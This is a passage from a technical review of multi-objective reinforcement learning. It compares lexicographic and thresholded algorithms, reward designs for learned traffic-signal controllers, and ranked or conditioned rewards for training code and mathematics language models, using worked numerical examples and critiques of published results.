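Their value-based algorithm keeps a separate estimate of each action's future return on every signal. Suppose the estimates are (10.0, 2) for action A, (9.9, 6) for B and (7.0, 9) for C, with a tolerance of 0.2. The learner removes C, which is more than 0.2 below A on the first signal, and then picks B because it is better than A on the second. The tolerance is necessary because the estimates contain errors. Without it, a meaningless difference of 0.001 on the first signal could decide every choice.

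The algorithm applies the same filter when it updates its estimates. It predicts the future return on the second signal using only actions that pass the test on the first. Otherwise, its predictions would include gains from actions that the ranking rules out.

Skalse and colleagues prove that the algorithm converges to a lexicographically best policy under several conditions. There must be finitely many situations and actions, and the learner must keep trying every action in every situation. The tolerance must be above zero but smaller than the smallest difference between any two actions' true values (presumably the smallest nonzero difference, since a tie would otherwise rule out every tolerance). They acknowledge that this last condition is strong, because designers generally cannot determine in advance how small the tolerance must be.

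For larger tolerances, the proven guarantee is weaker and covers only the top two signals. The eventual loss on each is at most the tolerance divided by 1 − γ, where γ is the discount per step. With a tolerance of 0.1 and a discount of 0.99, the loss could reach 10, because the learner may repeat a small sacrifice at every step.

The second family of algorithms adjusts the policy directly, which suits larger problems. It improves the first signal quickly and the second more slowly, with a penalty whenever the first falls below the level already reached. The same pattern continues down the list. Each penalty adjusts automatically during training. The algorithm is therefore always maximising a weighted sum, but the weights keep changing to prevent losses on the higher-ranked signals.

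### Experiments with separate rewards

On randomly generated tasks, Skalse and colleagues found that learning time grew less than proportionally with the number of signals. *Efficient Online Lexicographic Generalized Low-Rank Matrix Bandits* (2026) proves a related advantage for a simpler problem, in which the learner repeatedly chooses among options. In the most favourable case, the upper limit on total loss during learning grows with the square root of the number of objectives if the learner filters options in order, and with the number itself if it combines the objectives into one score. Because these are upper limits, the difference in actual losses may be smaller.

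Skalse and colleagues also tested their algorithms on three tasks with safety ranked above reward, against three methods that use constraints. They ran each algorithm ten times per task:

- In a pole-balancing task with a safe zone, their value-based algorithm earned the most reward of the safer methods. The two versions that adjust the policy directly reduced the cost more aggressively and earned less reward.
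- In a grid with unsafe squares, the value-based algorithm was the safest but earned no reward at all. The other two versions earned the most reward, and were about as safe as two of the constraint methods.
- At a busy road intersection, every method had about as many collisions as a policy that acts at random, although the learners still managed to increase their reward.

Skalse and colleagues call the last result graceful failure, because their algorithms improve the second goal when the first is too hard. Someone who ranked safety first might disagree, since the car reached its destination more often but was no safer. A ranking alone includes no rule for stopping when the top signal is unacceptable, so the designer would need to set a separate minimum.

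The algorithms also guarantee safety only in the policy they eventually reach, not during training. Their advantage over constraints is that the designer doesn't need to know what level of safety is possible. A constraint that is too strict has no solution, and one that is too loose permits avoidable risk.

Other researchers use the same structure in tasks whose rules set the order. *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (2026) trains separate value estimates and ranks the one for norm violations first and the one for the ordinary reward last.

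### Thresholds and the missing Bellman guarantee

*Thresholded Lexicographic Ordered Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning* (Tercan and Prabhu, 2024) distinguishes a threshold, the level at which a signal is good enough, from a tolerance, the allowed shortfall from the best value. "I need to arrive within 30 minutes" is a threshold, while "at most 20% slower than the fastest route" is a tolerance. When values are all above a threshold, the comparison treats them as equal and moves to the next signal. Unlike pairwise margins, thresholds cannot create cycles in the ranking, because the method caps each value at its threshold and then ranks the capped values strictly.

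A threshold on a total makes training with Q-learning difficult. Q-learning relies on the Bellman equation, which defines an action's value as its immediate reward plus the discounted value of the best action in the next situation. This works when the best way to continue doesn't depend on how the learner got there, but with a threshold it can. Suppose a driver has a $50 toll budget. A road that costs $20 is acceptable if the driver has spent $25 so far, but not if they have spent $40. A table with one entry per city can't represent both cases.

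Tercan and Prabhu fix this by including the remaining budget in the situation, after which a single reward is enough in their example. The driver earns nothing until the trip ends, then receives the value of the destination if the tolls stayed within budget, or a penalty proportional to the overspending. They prove that this reward preserves the thresholded ranking of trips. Two trips that overspend by the same amount tie, whatever their destinations are worth. *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Stochastic Shortest Path with Mixed Max-Sum Costs* (2025) takes a similar approach to planning when the top priority is to limit the highest cost at any moment of a run, by including the highest cost so far in the situation.

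With this remedy, the driver may avoid all destinations, because until it learns to stay within budget, every arrival brings a penalty and never arriving brings zero. If there are several thresholds, the designer also has to find out how many can be met together. That could take a separate training run for each attempt, and a failed run does not show whether the combination is impossible or just slow to learn.

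Thresholds and tolerances can both fail even in a tiny maze. Tercan and Prabhu give the goal top priority and the avoidance of bad tiles second priority. The direct route takes two steps and crosses a bad tile, and the clean detour takes four. Suppose the goal is worth 100 and each step of delay multiplies that by 0.9:

- At the start, the direct route is worth 90 and the detour 72.9. The learner will consider the detour only if the tolerance is at least 17.1.
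- On the last square before the goal, entering is worth 100, and bumping into the wall first is worth 90. The learner will insist on entering only if the tolerance is below 10.

No single tolerance meets both requirements unless the discount is below about 0.62, and designers usually set it close to 1. If the tolerance is wide enough for the detour, the learner may stand next to the goal indefinitely, because neither staying there nor stepping onto the goal touches a bad tile. An absolute threshold also fails. Only the final step reaches the full value of 100, so with a threshold of 100 the learner pursues the goal everywhere else and ignores the bad tiles.

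Tercan and Prabhu tried several fixes. One estimated future reward using the action that would be chosen based on the lower-priority signal, rather than the best action for the top signal. This stopped the learner from getting stuck, but the estimates began to oscillate. A buffer kept the oscillations from changing the policy, but the policy's quality then depended on the initial estimates. Another fix alternated between the two signals when choosing actions, and its success was highly sensitive to the settings.

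### Protecting higher priorities during each update

Tercan and Prabhu favour an alternative that adjusts the policy directly, without value estimates. For each signal, an algorithm can compute the *gradient*, the direction of change in the policy's parameters that would improve that signal fastest. Suppose a policy has two parameters, and the gradient is (0, 1) for the first signal and (3, −1) for the second. Following the second gradient would lower the second parameter and so harm the first signal. Projection removes the harmful part and leaves (3, 0), which improves the second signal without changing the first, at least for very small steps.

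Real steps have a finite size, so on a curved surface a step that starts out level can still lead downhill. Tercan and Prabhu therefore tilt the direction slightly towards the first gradient. A tilt of two degrees changes the step to about (2.96, 0.10). Their algorithm, LPA, improves the most important signal until it reaches its threshold, then improves the next while protecting the first.

They tested it on two mazes where thresholded Q-learning fails. In the first, avoiding bad tiles was the top priority, and 7 of 10 training runs produced a policy that succeeded in 90% of episodes. Only 4 of 10 did so in the second, where reaching the goal was the top priority. The third task was to find the right fruit in a tree with six nutrients. LPA succeeded with a suitable tilt, while thresholded Q-learning and projection without a tilt both failed. The approach can solve tasks on which thresholded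 Q-learning failed, but not yet reliably.

LPA still needs a threshold for every signal except the last. If a threshold is out of reach, the algorithm never moves on to the lower signals, and if it is too low, the algorithm stops improving an important signal too soon. *LPPG-RL* (Qiu, Wang and colleagues, AAAI 2026) criticises earlier methods for requiring this kind of tuning. Its method sets every tolerance to zero. Among the updates that do not harm any higher signal, it looks for the one closest to the lowest signal's gradient.

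Such an update may not exist, or it may leave a higher-ranked signal stuck at a poor level. LPPG-RL therefore picks a random number of signals from the top of the list at each update and ignores the rest. With four signals, a quarter of updates use only the first, so the learner keeps working on it even when lower-ranked signals are easier to improve.

Qiu and colleagues tested the method in a simulated square area with an obstacle between the start and the goal. The priorities were to stay inside the area, avoid the obstacle and reach the goal, in that order. The table gives average returns after a million steps, over ten runs, with higher values better:

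| Method | Stay inside | Avoid obstacle | Reach goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| LPA | 100 | −19 | 714 |
| Skalse and colleagues' method | 100 | −20 | 740 |
| LPPG-RL without random selection | 100 | −12 | 704 |
| LPPG-RL | 98 | 0 | 427 |

Only the full method avoided the obstacle completely, but its score on the goal was much lower as a result. A strict ranking still puts it last, because it scored 98 rather than 100 on staying inside. Qiu and colleagues attribute the shortfall to leftover randomness in training and count staying inside as achieved. That is reasonable, but it means they apply a tolerance when judging the results, although they set it to zero in training.

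The result was less clear with two goals. LPPG-RL was the only method that completed all four subtasks, but LPA also avoided the obstacle and scored slightly higher on the more important goal, 631 against 587. LPPG-RL's advantage came from the less important goal, where it scored 459 against LPA's 246. LPA's scores on that goal had a standard deviation of 604 between runs. Qiu and colleagues blame LPA's failures on the difficulty of setting its thresholds, so better thresholds might have narrowed the gap.

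The extra computation is small when there are few signals. With one goal, finding each update took 0.93 milliseconds, compared with 18.3 milliseconds for the fastest general-purpose solver. With 100 goals, it took about three seconds, and the speed advantage had disappeared.

The extended version, *LPPG-RL* (2025), also compares the method directly with a weighted sum on a simulated humanoid robot. The order was to stay healthy (mainly by not falling), then move forward, then save energy. The weighted sum used the task's default weights, and each method had five runs:

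| Measurement | Weighted sum | LPPG-RL |
|---|---|---|
| Staying healthy | 571 ± 53 | 543 ± 30 |
| Moving forward | 62 ± 22 | 108 ± 32 |
| Energy cost (lower is better) | 27 ± 3 | 16 ± 1 |
| Reported total reward | 620 ± 68 | 624 ± 54 |

LPPG-RL moved forward much faster and used less energy, but it scored slightly lower on the top-ranked signal. The total was almost the same. The paper calls the default weights suboptimal and suggests a higher weight on moving forward, so a tuned weighted sum might have closed part of the gap. LPPG-RL does not require anyone to choose weights, but unlike HERON it needs a specialised training algorithm that computes a separate gradient for every signal.

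## Traffic signal control

A learned traffic controller repeatedly decides whether to keep the current light or switch to another direction. The results are harder to judge because frequent switching shortens waits on side streets but loses time to yellow lights, and a junction that clears its own traffic quickly can congest the next one. The studies below all used simulators that model each vehicle individually, so none of them shows how a controller would perform on a real street.

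### Six signals and a hand-made reward

Zhang, Yang and Zha (2019), in *Integrating independent and centralized multi-agent reinforcement learning for traffic signal network optimization*, gave every traffic light its own learning agent. Each agent reads the traffic on its incoming lanes, the current light, and how long that light has been on. Its reward is a weighted sum of six signals, computed over five-second intervals:

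| Signal | What it measures | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Queue length | Vehicles moving slower than 0.1 metres per second | −0.5 |
| Waiting time | Minutes since a vehicle last moved faster than that | −0.5 |
| Delay | 1 − (average speed ÷ maximum allowed speed), for each lane | −0.5 |
| Emergency stops | Vehicles that lose more than 4.5 metres per second of speed within a second | −0.25 |
| Phase changes | Times the light switches | −1 |
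| Vehicles passed | Vehicles that get through the junction | +1 |

Three of the weights are equal, but the signals differ greatly in influence. Zhang and colleagues report these results on a grid of four junctions, where QCOMBO is their own learning algorithm:

| Controller | Queue | Wait | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| QCOMBO | 1.80 | 0.03 | 3.30 |
| Fixed schedule, switching every 30 seconds | 36.14 | 6.90 | 3.51 |
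| Random switching | 26.57 | 2.49 | 3.65 |
| Agents learning independently | 23.92 | 191.98 | 3.44 |

If these figures are in the same units as the reward, replacing the fixed schedule with QCOMBO raises the reward by 17.2 through shorter queues, 3.4 through shorter waits and only 0.1 through less delay. Giving delay the same weight as queue length would not have made them equally important.

Waiting time usually counts for less than queue length, but it outweighs everything else in the formula once a controller strands cars. The independent agents' waiting time averaged 192, with a standard deviation of 271 across five runs, so cars must have been stuck for a very long time in some of those runs.

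Random switching also produced shorter queues than the fixed schedule, so beating that schedule is a low bar.

### Two verdicts on one comparison

Suppose two runs differ only in queue length and waiting time. The first has a queue of 10 and a wait of 60, and the second has a queue of 14 and a wait of 50.

- The weighted sum gives the short-queue run −5 − 30 = −35 and the short-wait run −7 − 25 = −32, so it prefers the short-wait run.
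- A ranking with queue length first and a margin of 3 prefers the short-queue run. The queues differ by 4, which is more than the margin, so the waits are never compared.

The formula counts one queued vehicle the same as one unit of waiting, so saving 10 units outweighs 4 extra vehicles. The ranking does not convert between the two. With a margin of 4, though, the queues would tie, and the short-wait run would win as long as the margin on waiting time was below 10.

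The weighted sum's ranking of the two runs also depends on the unit of waiting time. The calculation above takes the waits to be in minutes, as Zhang and colleagues do. If they were 60 and 50 seconds, the formula would use 1 and 0.83 minutes, the scores would be −5.5 and −7.4, and the short-queue run would win under both methods. Anyone who reuses published weights therefore has to use the same units. Bukharin and colleagues reuse these six weights but don't give a unit for waiting time in their list of signals.

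### HERON on a two-by-two grid

Bukharin and colleagues tested HERON on four simulated junctions joined by 400-metre roads. Each incoming lane received 700 cars an hour, and the agent at each junction made a decision every second. All the agents learned with QCOMBO, which trains each one on its own junction's reward but keeps its estimates consistent with the reward of the whole network.

The ranking they describe for this task puts queue length first, waiting time second and the other four signals below. They compared HERON with three kinds of baseline:

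- a weighted sum whose weights shrink by a fixed factor down the ranking, with ten factors tried
- ensembles of single-signal policies
- a policy trained directly on the formula of Zhang and colleagues

HERON scored higher than every baseline (p < 0.005), so chance is an unlikely explanation. The p-value does not measure the size of the gain, however.

The scoring method makes the result harder to interpret. An earlier version of the paper by Bukharin and colleagues states in its main text that the "ground-truth reward" is the same hand-made formula. One baseline was therefore trained on the exact measure used to compare the methods, and HERON still scored higher than that baseline.

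If training always found the best policy, training on another reward could not produce a higher score on the formula than training on the formula itself. The result therefore suggests that the learned reward was easier to learn from. It is not evidence that a ranking captures a city's priorities better than weights do. Bukharin and colleagues offer a similar explanation, that a weighted sum can obscure a large change in one signal, while HERON's comparisons detect it.

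The original results for QCOMBO complicate this explanation. Zhang and colleagues say that QCOMBO, trained on their formula, converged to a globally optimal policy on a similar grid with the same rate of traffic. If so, HERON could hardly have improved on it. But they don't prove that the policy was optimal, and the two experiments differ in ways that could matter. For example, their agents chose actions every five seconds to keep the lights from flickering. Longer training on the formula would help show whether HERON finds better policies or just finds good ones sooner.

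A ranking was also easy to use on the grid, because traffic was equally heavy from every side and no street needed priority. Zhang and colleagues also tested a harder network, in which a busy main road crosses a nearly empty side street and then a busy one. The light at the nearly empty street should sometimes stop traffic on the main road, even though hardly anyone is waiting to cross, because the next junction is already full. Independent agents mostly left the main road green, and their average queue was 29.8, compared with 1.1 for QCOMBO.

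HERON ranks feedback signals, not junctions, so its ranking doesn't determine which junction's queue matters more in a network like this. Zhang and colleagues use a second set of weights for that, with PageRank, an algorithm originally developed to rank web pages, giving well-connected junctions more weight.

HERON's baselines did not include a conventional controller, so the experiment only compares ways of writing a reward. A city would need other evidence before replacing its current signal control.

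### Changing the order of the signals

Changing the second-ranked signal altered the policies' behaviour, as described earlier. Bukharin and colleagues also tried ranking vehicles passed, waiting time or delay first. HERON could beat the weighted-sum baseline on the hand-made formula with any of the three on top. This is reassuring for a designer who is unsure of the exact order, and it suggests that the signals on this grid mostly improve together.

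Waiting time was the exception. Performance became unstable when waiting time ranked low, because a policy that gives it little weight may leave a few cars standing for a long time. The formula penalizes long waits heavily. In the independent agents' runs, a wait of 192 subtracted 96 points, eight times as much as the queue did.

Bukharin and colleagues say that a designer can easily allow for this when choosing the order, which is true if the designer knows about the problem. A designer who doesn't could reasonably rank waiting time fourth or fifth, because short queues usually mean short waits, and discover the stranded cars only after training. The weighted sum offers some protection, since a long enough wait outweighs any other signal.

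Changing how waiting time is measured may help more than ranking it higher. Payra, Jagadish and colleagues (2026), in *SIGMA*, record the longest wait on each approach to the junction. One stranded car can raise that number but may barely change the average for a busy lane.

### A new speed limit halfway through training

Bukharin and colleagues tested whether HERON's insensitivity to scale helps when traffic changes during training. They started with a speed limit of 35 miles per hour, changed it halfway through to 25, 30, 40 or 45, and scored each policy under the new limit.

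HERON reached a high reward at all four limits. The weighted sum was sensitive to changes in the limit with the learning rate that worked best under the original one. A learning rate 100 times smaller made it more stable, but it learned slowly and ended with a lower reward.

This fits the theory, but the two learning rates compared are far apart. A rate in between, or one that rises again after the change, might have made the weighted sum both stable and quick to adapt. The test also changed only the speed of the cars. A sudden doubling of traffic, as at rush hour, would be more severe.

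### The cost of finding good weights

HERON's clearest practical advantage in this task is that it needs less tuning. Bukharin and colleagues compared four situations:

| Method | What the designer knows |
|---|---|
| HERON | The full ranking |
| HERON | The top three signals, but not their order |
| Weighted sum with shrinking weights | The full ranking |
| Weighted sum with free weights | Nothing about importance |

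The last case used Bayesian optimisation, which uses the results so far to pick the next weights to try. It found weights that produced good policies, but it needed 5 to 15 times as many attempts as HERON. Because HERON's training runs are longer, this amounts to roughly 4 to 12 times the computing time.

Part of this gap reflects the different information each method started with. Three signals can be ordered in only six ways, while the Bayesian search had to explore six continuous weights. In the fairer comparison, both methods were given the full ranking, and both versions of HERON still did better than the weighted sum. But that weighted sum could vary only one number, the factor by which the weights shrink. Nobody tested a search over free weights that started from the ranking.

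The comparison also assumes an agreed score, because an automatic search needs a number to maximise. A city that had such a score could train on it directly. Without one, an engineer has to judge each policy, so every attempt that HERON avoids saves the engineer time. This strengthens the case for HERON, provided the first ranking is close to right.

### A written goal in place of a ranking

Zhao, Cahill and Dusparic (2026), in *Balancing Multiple Objectives in Urban Traffic Control with Reinforcement Learning from AI Feedback*, also removed the ranking. They wrote the goal in plain language and asked a small language model, GPT-4.1 nano, to label the pairs. For each pair, the model read descriptions of two stretches of traffic, assessed each on every objective, and then chose one or answered that it was unsure. They then trained a reward model on these choices, as in HERON.

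Their first test used a single four-way junction with three times as much traffic from the east and west as from the north and south. The instruction was to reduce environmental impact while giving up little or no throughput. For comparison, they trained nine policies on weighted sums of throughput and emissions and kept the best.

The language-model version came fairly close to that policy on throughput, but traffic under it emitted about 65 grams of carbon dioxide per second, 8% more than the 60 under that policy. It did better than policies trained on throughput alone or emissions alone. Early in training it learned more slowly than the others, which Zhao and colleagues attribute to the reward changing along with the policy.

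So one training run came close to the best of nine. Each run needed about 20,000 labels, which cost 10 to 20 cents based on the paper's estimate of one to two million tokens. That is only 50 to 100 tokens per label, which seems too few for two written descriptions and an analysis. The true cost may be higher, but even ten times as much would be only $1 to $2 per run.

The language model was unsure about 44% of the pairs, and the program discarded them. This may be less wasteful than it sounds, because the program deliberately chose pairs on which three copies of the reward model disagreed, and many of those were probably close calls. The accuracy of the remaining labels matters more. Both signals were available as numbers, so it would be easy to check the labels by counting how often the language model preferred traffic that was worse on both.

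A ranking could have expressed the same instruction, since "little or no loss of throughput" amounts to putting throughput first, with a margin, and emissions second. A short program could have applied that rule to every pair consistently and free of charge. Zhao and colleagues cite HERON as related work but don't compare their method with it, so their results don't show whether the language model added anything. A language model would be more useful for goals that no sensor measures.

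The winning weighted sum gave throughput a weight of 0.7 and emissions 0.3, but the weights alone don't show which mattered more because the two are measured in different units. With throughput counted in vehicles and emissions in grams per second, one extra vehicle offsets about 2.3 grams per second. In an example from Zhao and colleagues, 4 vehicles passed in five seconds and emissions averaged 76 grams per second, so throughput would add 2.8 to the reward and emissions would subtract about 23.

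### Steering between two streets

The second test by Zhao and colleagues made the conflict unavoidable. Demand was equal in all directions, and the written instructions favoured one direction to different degrees:

| Instruction about the north-south direction | Share of throughput |
|---|---|
| Balance both directions | About half |
| Prioritise it, because buses use it | 58% |
| Ensure high throughput, because there may be emergency vehicles | 77% |

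Stronger wording produced a stronger preference, as an operator would want. But the word "prioritise" does not imply 58%, so an operator who wanted 65% would have to try different wordings and retrain each time, much as an engineer adjusts weights.

The percentages also understate how much east-west traffic was held back. Demand was equal on the two streets, so if north-south cars made up 77% of those that got through, at most about 30% of east-west cars did (23 ÷ 77), even if every north-south car got through. With a 58% share, the maximum is about 72%. Holding back most of the cross traffic may be right while an ambulance passes, but no city would run a junction that way all day. A table showing each street's throughput under several policies would let people see this effect before choosing an instruction.

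### Computing frontiers for traffic signals

Saiki and Arai (2023) used multi-objective reinforcement learning to adapt traffic signals to changing traffic. At a junction, green for one road means red for the other, and the best balance depends on the ratio of traffic between them. A controller trained on one ratio may do badly on another. Saiki and Arai therefore computed a policy for each ratio and switched policies as the ratio changed. This gave shorter average travel times than rule-based control and single-objective reinforcement learning in every environment they tested, with both steady and changing ratios.

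In this example, the city always wants short average travel times, but the average depends on how many drivers use each road. If one road carries 600 cars an hour and the other 200, saving each driver a minute on the busier road counts three times as much. The city can calculate the weights from its traffic counts, so it needs a set of policies but doesn't have to debate which one to use.

Zhang and colleagues found less need for switching. They trained one QCOMBO policy on each of three traffic patterns and tested all three on patterns not used in training. The policies performed about equally well. An agent that reads the current queues can adapt to some changes by itself, so a city should check whether one policy trained on varied traffic is good enough before training a set of them.

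The most detailed traffic frontiers come from a controller that doesn't learn. *C-MP* (Ahmed, Liu and Gayah, 2024) extends Max Pressure, a rule that gives green to the movements with the most vehicles waiting upstream and the most room downstream. C-MP also takes speed into account, so that groups of moving cars can pass through several junctions without stopping. One setting controls how much extra weight moving cars get as they approach, and another controls how much the rule discounts cars already moving away.

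Ahmed and colleagues simulated a main road with eight junctions, where demand was five times as high at each main-road entrance as at each side-street entrance. They tested 451 combinations of two settings, with 11 values of one and 41 of the other, and ran each combination ten times at two levels of demand. They plotted total travel time against main-road travel time and against fuel use.

| Demand | Vehicles per hour | Controllers on the frontier for main-road travel time | Controllers on the frontier for fuel use |
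|---|---|---|---|
| Medium | 6,336 | C-MP and two older versions of Max Pressure | C-MP and one older version |
| High | 7,656 | C-MP only | C-MP only |

The conflict between fuel use and travel time changed with demand. In medium traffic, giving more priority to approaching groups of cars steadily raised total travel time, because drivers on the side streets waited longer. Fuel use fell at first, since cars on the main road stopped less often, and then rose. A city could therefore save some fuel by accepting longer travel times. In heavy traffic, fuel use and total travel time followed similar curves, so the two goals conflicted much less. Pathare and colleagues also found that the shape of their truck's frontier depended on traffic. A frontier computed for the afternoon may therefore be misleading at rush hour.

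Ahmed and colleagues compared C-MP only with other rule-based controllers, so their results can't be used to judge whether reinforcement learning would find better trade-offs. They do show that finding a frontier doesn't require a specialised learning algorithm. A city that already has a simulator and an adjustable controller can run many settings, plot the results and remove the dominated ones.

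### When one reward is enough

*Momentum Based Reward Design for Low Emission Traffic Signal Control* (2026) shows that throughput and emissions do not always conflict. It proposes a single reward for keeping vehicles moving, with no weights to set by hand. At one simulated junction, this reward gave the highest throughput, the shortest queues and the lowest emissions of all the methods tested, with competitive travel times. Rewards based on a single measure of congestion tended to improve one result at the expense of others.

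The likely reason is that cars that stop and start burn more fuel and also clear a junction more slowly, so smoother traffic improves both feedback signals. The test covered only an isolated junction with two phases, full information about the traffic and one learning algorithm. On a main road with side streets, as in the C-MP study, keeping most cars moving can mean making a few wait.

### Choosing for a particular junction

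Emergency vehicle delay works well as the top-ranked feedback signal because few people would delay an ambulance to shorten a queue. When there is no ambulance, all trajectories tie on this signal and are compared on the next one. But ambulances are rare. If one trajectory in a hundred includes a delayed ambulance, only about 2% of random pairs differ on the top signal, so the reward model has few examples to learn it from. The designer should add many more such trajectories to the training data.

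Emergency priorities also start and stop within minutes, but HERON's ranking is fixed before training. Payra and colleagues handle this with a language model that turns an operator's written instruction into a list of priorities, which a trained controller takes as input when it sets the lights. On four simulated junctions based on Kolkata, the system reduced both average and emergency waiting times compared with fixed schedules, sensor-triggered lights and a standard learning controller.

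A ranking also suits a city that has already settled its priorities, such as short queues first and short waits second. HERON's traffic experiment comes closest to this case, and needing less tuning is a good reason to use a ranking here. The city should still rank waiting time high and check whether the trained controller leaves cars stranded.

When streets compete, a frontier is the better choice, because a gain for the main road is a loss for particular people on the side streets. Ranking the feedback signals doesn't determine how large a loss those people should accept. A frontier is also better for throughput and emissions if single-signal training shows a real conflict between them, and for demand that shifts during the day if one policy can't cope with it.

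Cities that tune weights by hand may already have most of what they need to plot a rough Pareto frontier. Zhao and colleagues trained nine policies to find one good weighting. Plotting all nine would have taken almost no extra work and shown how much each cut in emissions reduced throughput.

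## Code generation and other language-model training

Most users would reject a program that fails its tests, however short or tidy it is, so ranking the feedback signals suits code generation better than it suits traffic. Tests also measure the most important signal automatically and with little effort. Other language-model training is similar when a computer can check the answers, as in mathematics, and the designer also wants them to be short.

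### From hand-set steps to ranked signals

CodeRL, which Hung Le and co-authors published in 2022, ran each generated program against unit tests (small checks of whether it gives the right output) and assigned one of four rewards:

| Result | Reward |
|---|---|
| Fails to compile | −1.0 |
| Crashes while running | −0.6 |
| Runs but fails a test | −0.3 |
| Passes every test | +1.0 |

The task determines how these results rank, but Le and co-authors had to choose the size of each step between them, which affects what training favours. Suppose one style of programming solves 30% of problems and fails to compile on the rest, while another always runs but never solves a problem. The first averages a reward of −0.4 and the second −0.3, so training favours the style that never solves a problem. Every program that runs but fails a test also gets −0.3, whether it passes nine tests out of ten or none.

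Bukharin and colleagues replaced the steps with HERON's comparisons. They ranked the share of tests passed first, the type of error second, and structural similarity to expert solutions third. HERON's labels still record only the order of results, so they don't rule out a preference for the style that never works.

They trained a small model, CodeT5+, first to imitate expert programs and then with each reward. The main test was APPS, a set of 5,000 Python problems, with 200 generated programs per problem. They also tested the models on MBPP, 974 basic problems that they had not used in training. The table gives pass@k, the percentage of problems that at least one of k submissions solves:

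| Training reward | APPS pass@1 | APPS pass@50 | MBPP pass@1 | MBPP pass@5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeRL | 1.71 | 9.81 | 6.58 | 16.24 |
| PPOCoder | 1.23 | 7.62 | 6.58 | 15.85 |
| HERON | 1.72 | 10.19 | 7.40 | 16.54 |

With one submission on APPS, HERON leads CodeRL by 0.01 percentage points. With 50 submissions, it solves about 19 more problems out of 5,000, and Bukharin and colleagues report that the gains at larger numbers of submissions are statistically significant. They suggest that HERON rewards promising programs that fail some tests, which encourages more varied solutions. This explanation fits the APPS results, where the lead grows with the number of submissions, but on MBPP the lead shrinks from 0.82 points to 0.30.

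PPOCoder's reward is a weighted sum of CodeRL's stepped reward and similarity to expert programs. It did worse than CodeRL on APPS, although HERON did well when it ranked the same similarity signal last. This is some evidence for ranking, but part of the gap probably comes from tuning or chance. One of the four similarity weights tried was 0.001, which leaves CodeRL's reward almost unchanged, so a well-tuned version should have scored close to CodeRL's 1.71. The researchers also left out several of PPOCoder's original signals because tuning them would have taken too many resources.

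All these models solved fewer than 2% of APPS problems on the first attempt, so the experiment tests a ranking where success is very rare. Lower-ranked signals probably help less once a model regularly passes its tests.

### A multiplier that can reverse the order

For code, Bukharin and colleagues also multiply HERON's learned reward by α^F, where F is 3 for a program that passes every test, 2 for one that fails a test and 1 for one with an error. They tried 1, 2 and 3 for α. At α = 3 the multipliers are 27, 9 and 3, which widens the gaps between good and bad programs as long as the learned scores are positive.

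If the scores are negative, the multiplier can reverse the ranking:

| Program | Learned score | After rescaling | Rescaled after adding 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passes every test | −0.2 | −5.4 | 48.6 |
| Fails a test | −0.5 | −4.5 | 13.5 |
| Has an error | −1.0 | −3.0 | 3.0 |

The program that passes has the highest score before rescaling and the lowest after. Scores can be negative because the Bradley-Terry model fixes only the differences between them, and the rescaling formula has no term that keeps them positive. A designer who copies the method should shift the scores above zero before rescaling them. The designer then also has to choose the size of the shift, because it changes the ratios between the rescaled rewards.

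As one explanation for HERON's results, Bukharin and colleagues suggest that its smooth reward may be easier to learn from than CodeRL's stepped reward. The multiplier also complicates this explanation, because any α above 1 reintroduces steps.

### Learning from a group of answers

Most recent work on language models uses *group relative policy optimisation* (GRPO). For each question, the model writes a group of answers and a program scores them. The *advantage* of an answer is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely, and limits how far each update can change the model. If two of four answers are correct, and correct answers get a reward of 1 and the others 0, the advantages are 0.87 for the correct answers and −0.87 for the others. GRPO uses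 the group's average in place of the separate network that older methods need to estimate the expected reward.

If every answer in a group gets the same reward, every advantage is zero and the group provides no training signal. This becomes common as a model improves. In *From Absolute to Relative*, Niu, He and colleagues (2026) found that the share of questions with mixed results fell below 40% late in training.

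When there are several rewards, designers usually add them up and apply GRPO to the total. In the NVIDIA paper *GDPO*, Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) argue that this hides differences between answers. For example, with two answers and two yes-or-no rewards, if the first answer earns nothing and the second earns one reward, their advantages are −0.71 and 0.71. If the second answer earns both rewards instead, the advantages are the same, because the standard deviation doubles along with the difference between the totals.

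GDPO normalises each reward separately, adds the results, and then rescales the advantages across the whole batch of questions so that they don't grow with the number of rewards. Before rescaling, the advantages are ±0.71 for earning one reward and ±1.41 for earning both.

Normalising each reward separately does not recover every distinction lost by summing them. Suppose two answers earn only the first reward and a third earns only the second, so that each totals 1. The summed reward gives all three an advantage of zero. With equal weights, GDPO's separately normalised values also cancel exactly, because one reward is 1 whenever the other is 0, although Liu and colleagues say that GDPO would give non-zero advantages here.

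### Paying for brevity only when the answer is right

Liu and colleagues trained DeepSeek-R1-7B, a small reasoning model, on mathematics with one reward for a correct answer and another for staying within 4,000 tokens (the word fragments a model reads and writes). Staying within the limit was much easier to learn than answering correctly. A smaller model reached the maximum length reward within about 100 training steps, while its correctness fell.

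Halving the weight on length barely changed behaviour. On AIME, a hard mathematics competition, the share of over-long answers shifted by 0.2 percentage points with GRPO and 0.6 with GDPO. Only a weight of 0.25 had a clear effect.

Liu and colleagues attribute the problem to the difference in difficulty between the two goals. Another reason is that GRPO divides each reward's difference from the group mean by the group's standard deviation. When every answer in a group is wrong, the rewards differ only because of length. Halving the length weight then halves both the differences from the mean and the standard deviation, so the advantages stay the same.

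A *conditioned reward* works better. It pays for a lesser goal only when the more important goal has been met, so here a short answer earns the length reward only if it is correct. The AIME results were:

| Training | Accuracy | Answers over 4,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| None | 55.4% | 85.6% |
| GRPO | 50.2% | 2.1% |
| GDPO | 53.1% | 0.2% |
| GRPO, conditioned length | 53.3% | 29.2% |
| GDPO, conditioned length | 57.7% | 12.3% |

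Without the condition, both methods made the model less accurate than it was before training. GDPO with the condition raised accuracy on AIME by 2.3 points over the original model and still removed most of the over-long answers. Accuracy rose from 84.0% to 85.9% on AMC, another competition, and stayed at 93.9% on the easier MATH benchmark. The exact size of the AIME gain is uncertain because AIME has only 30 problems a year and the paper doesn't report how much these figures vary between training runs.

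A worked example shows what the condition changes. Suppose a model writes 16 answers, of which seven are correct and short, one is correct but long, and eight are wrong and short. Before GDPO's final rescaling, the advantages are:

| Answer | Summed rewards | GDPO | GDPO, conditioned length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, short | 1.10 | 1.22 | 2.07 |
| Correct, long | −0.85 | −2.78 | 0.11 |
| Wrong, short | −0.85 | −0.72 | −1.82 |

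Summing the rewards treats the long correct answer as no better than a wrong one. GDPO treats it as much worse, because it is the only long answer in the group and normalising each reward separately magnifies rare differences. The condition puts the three kinds of answer in the intended order.

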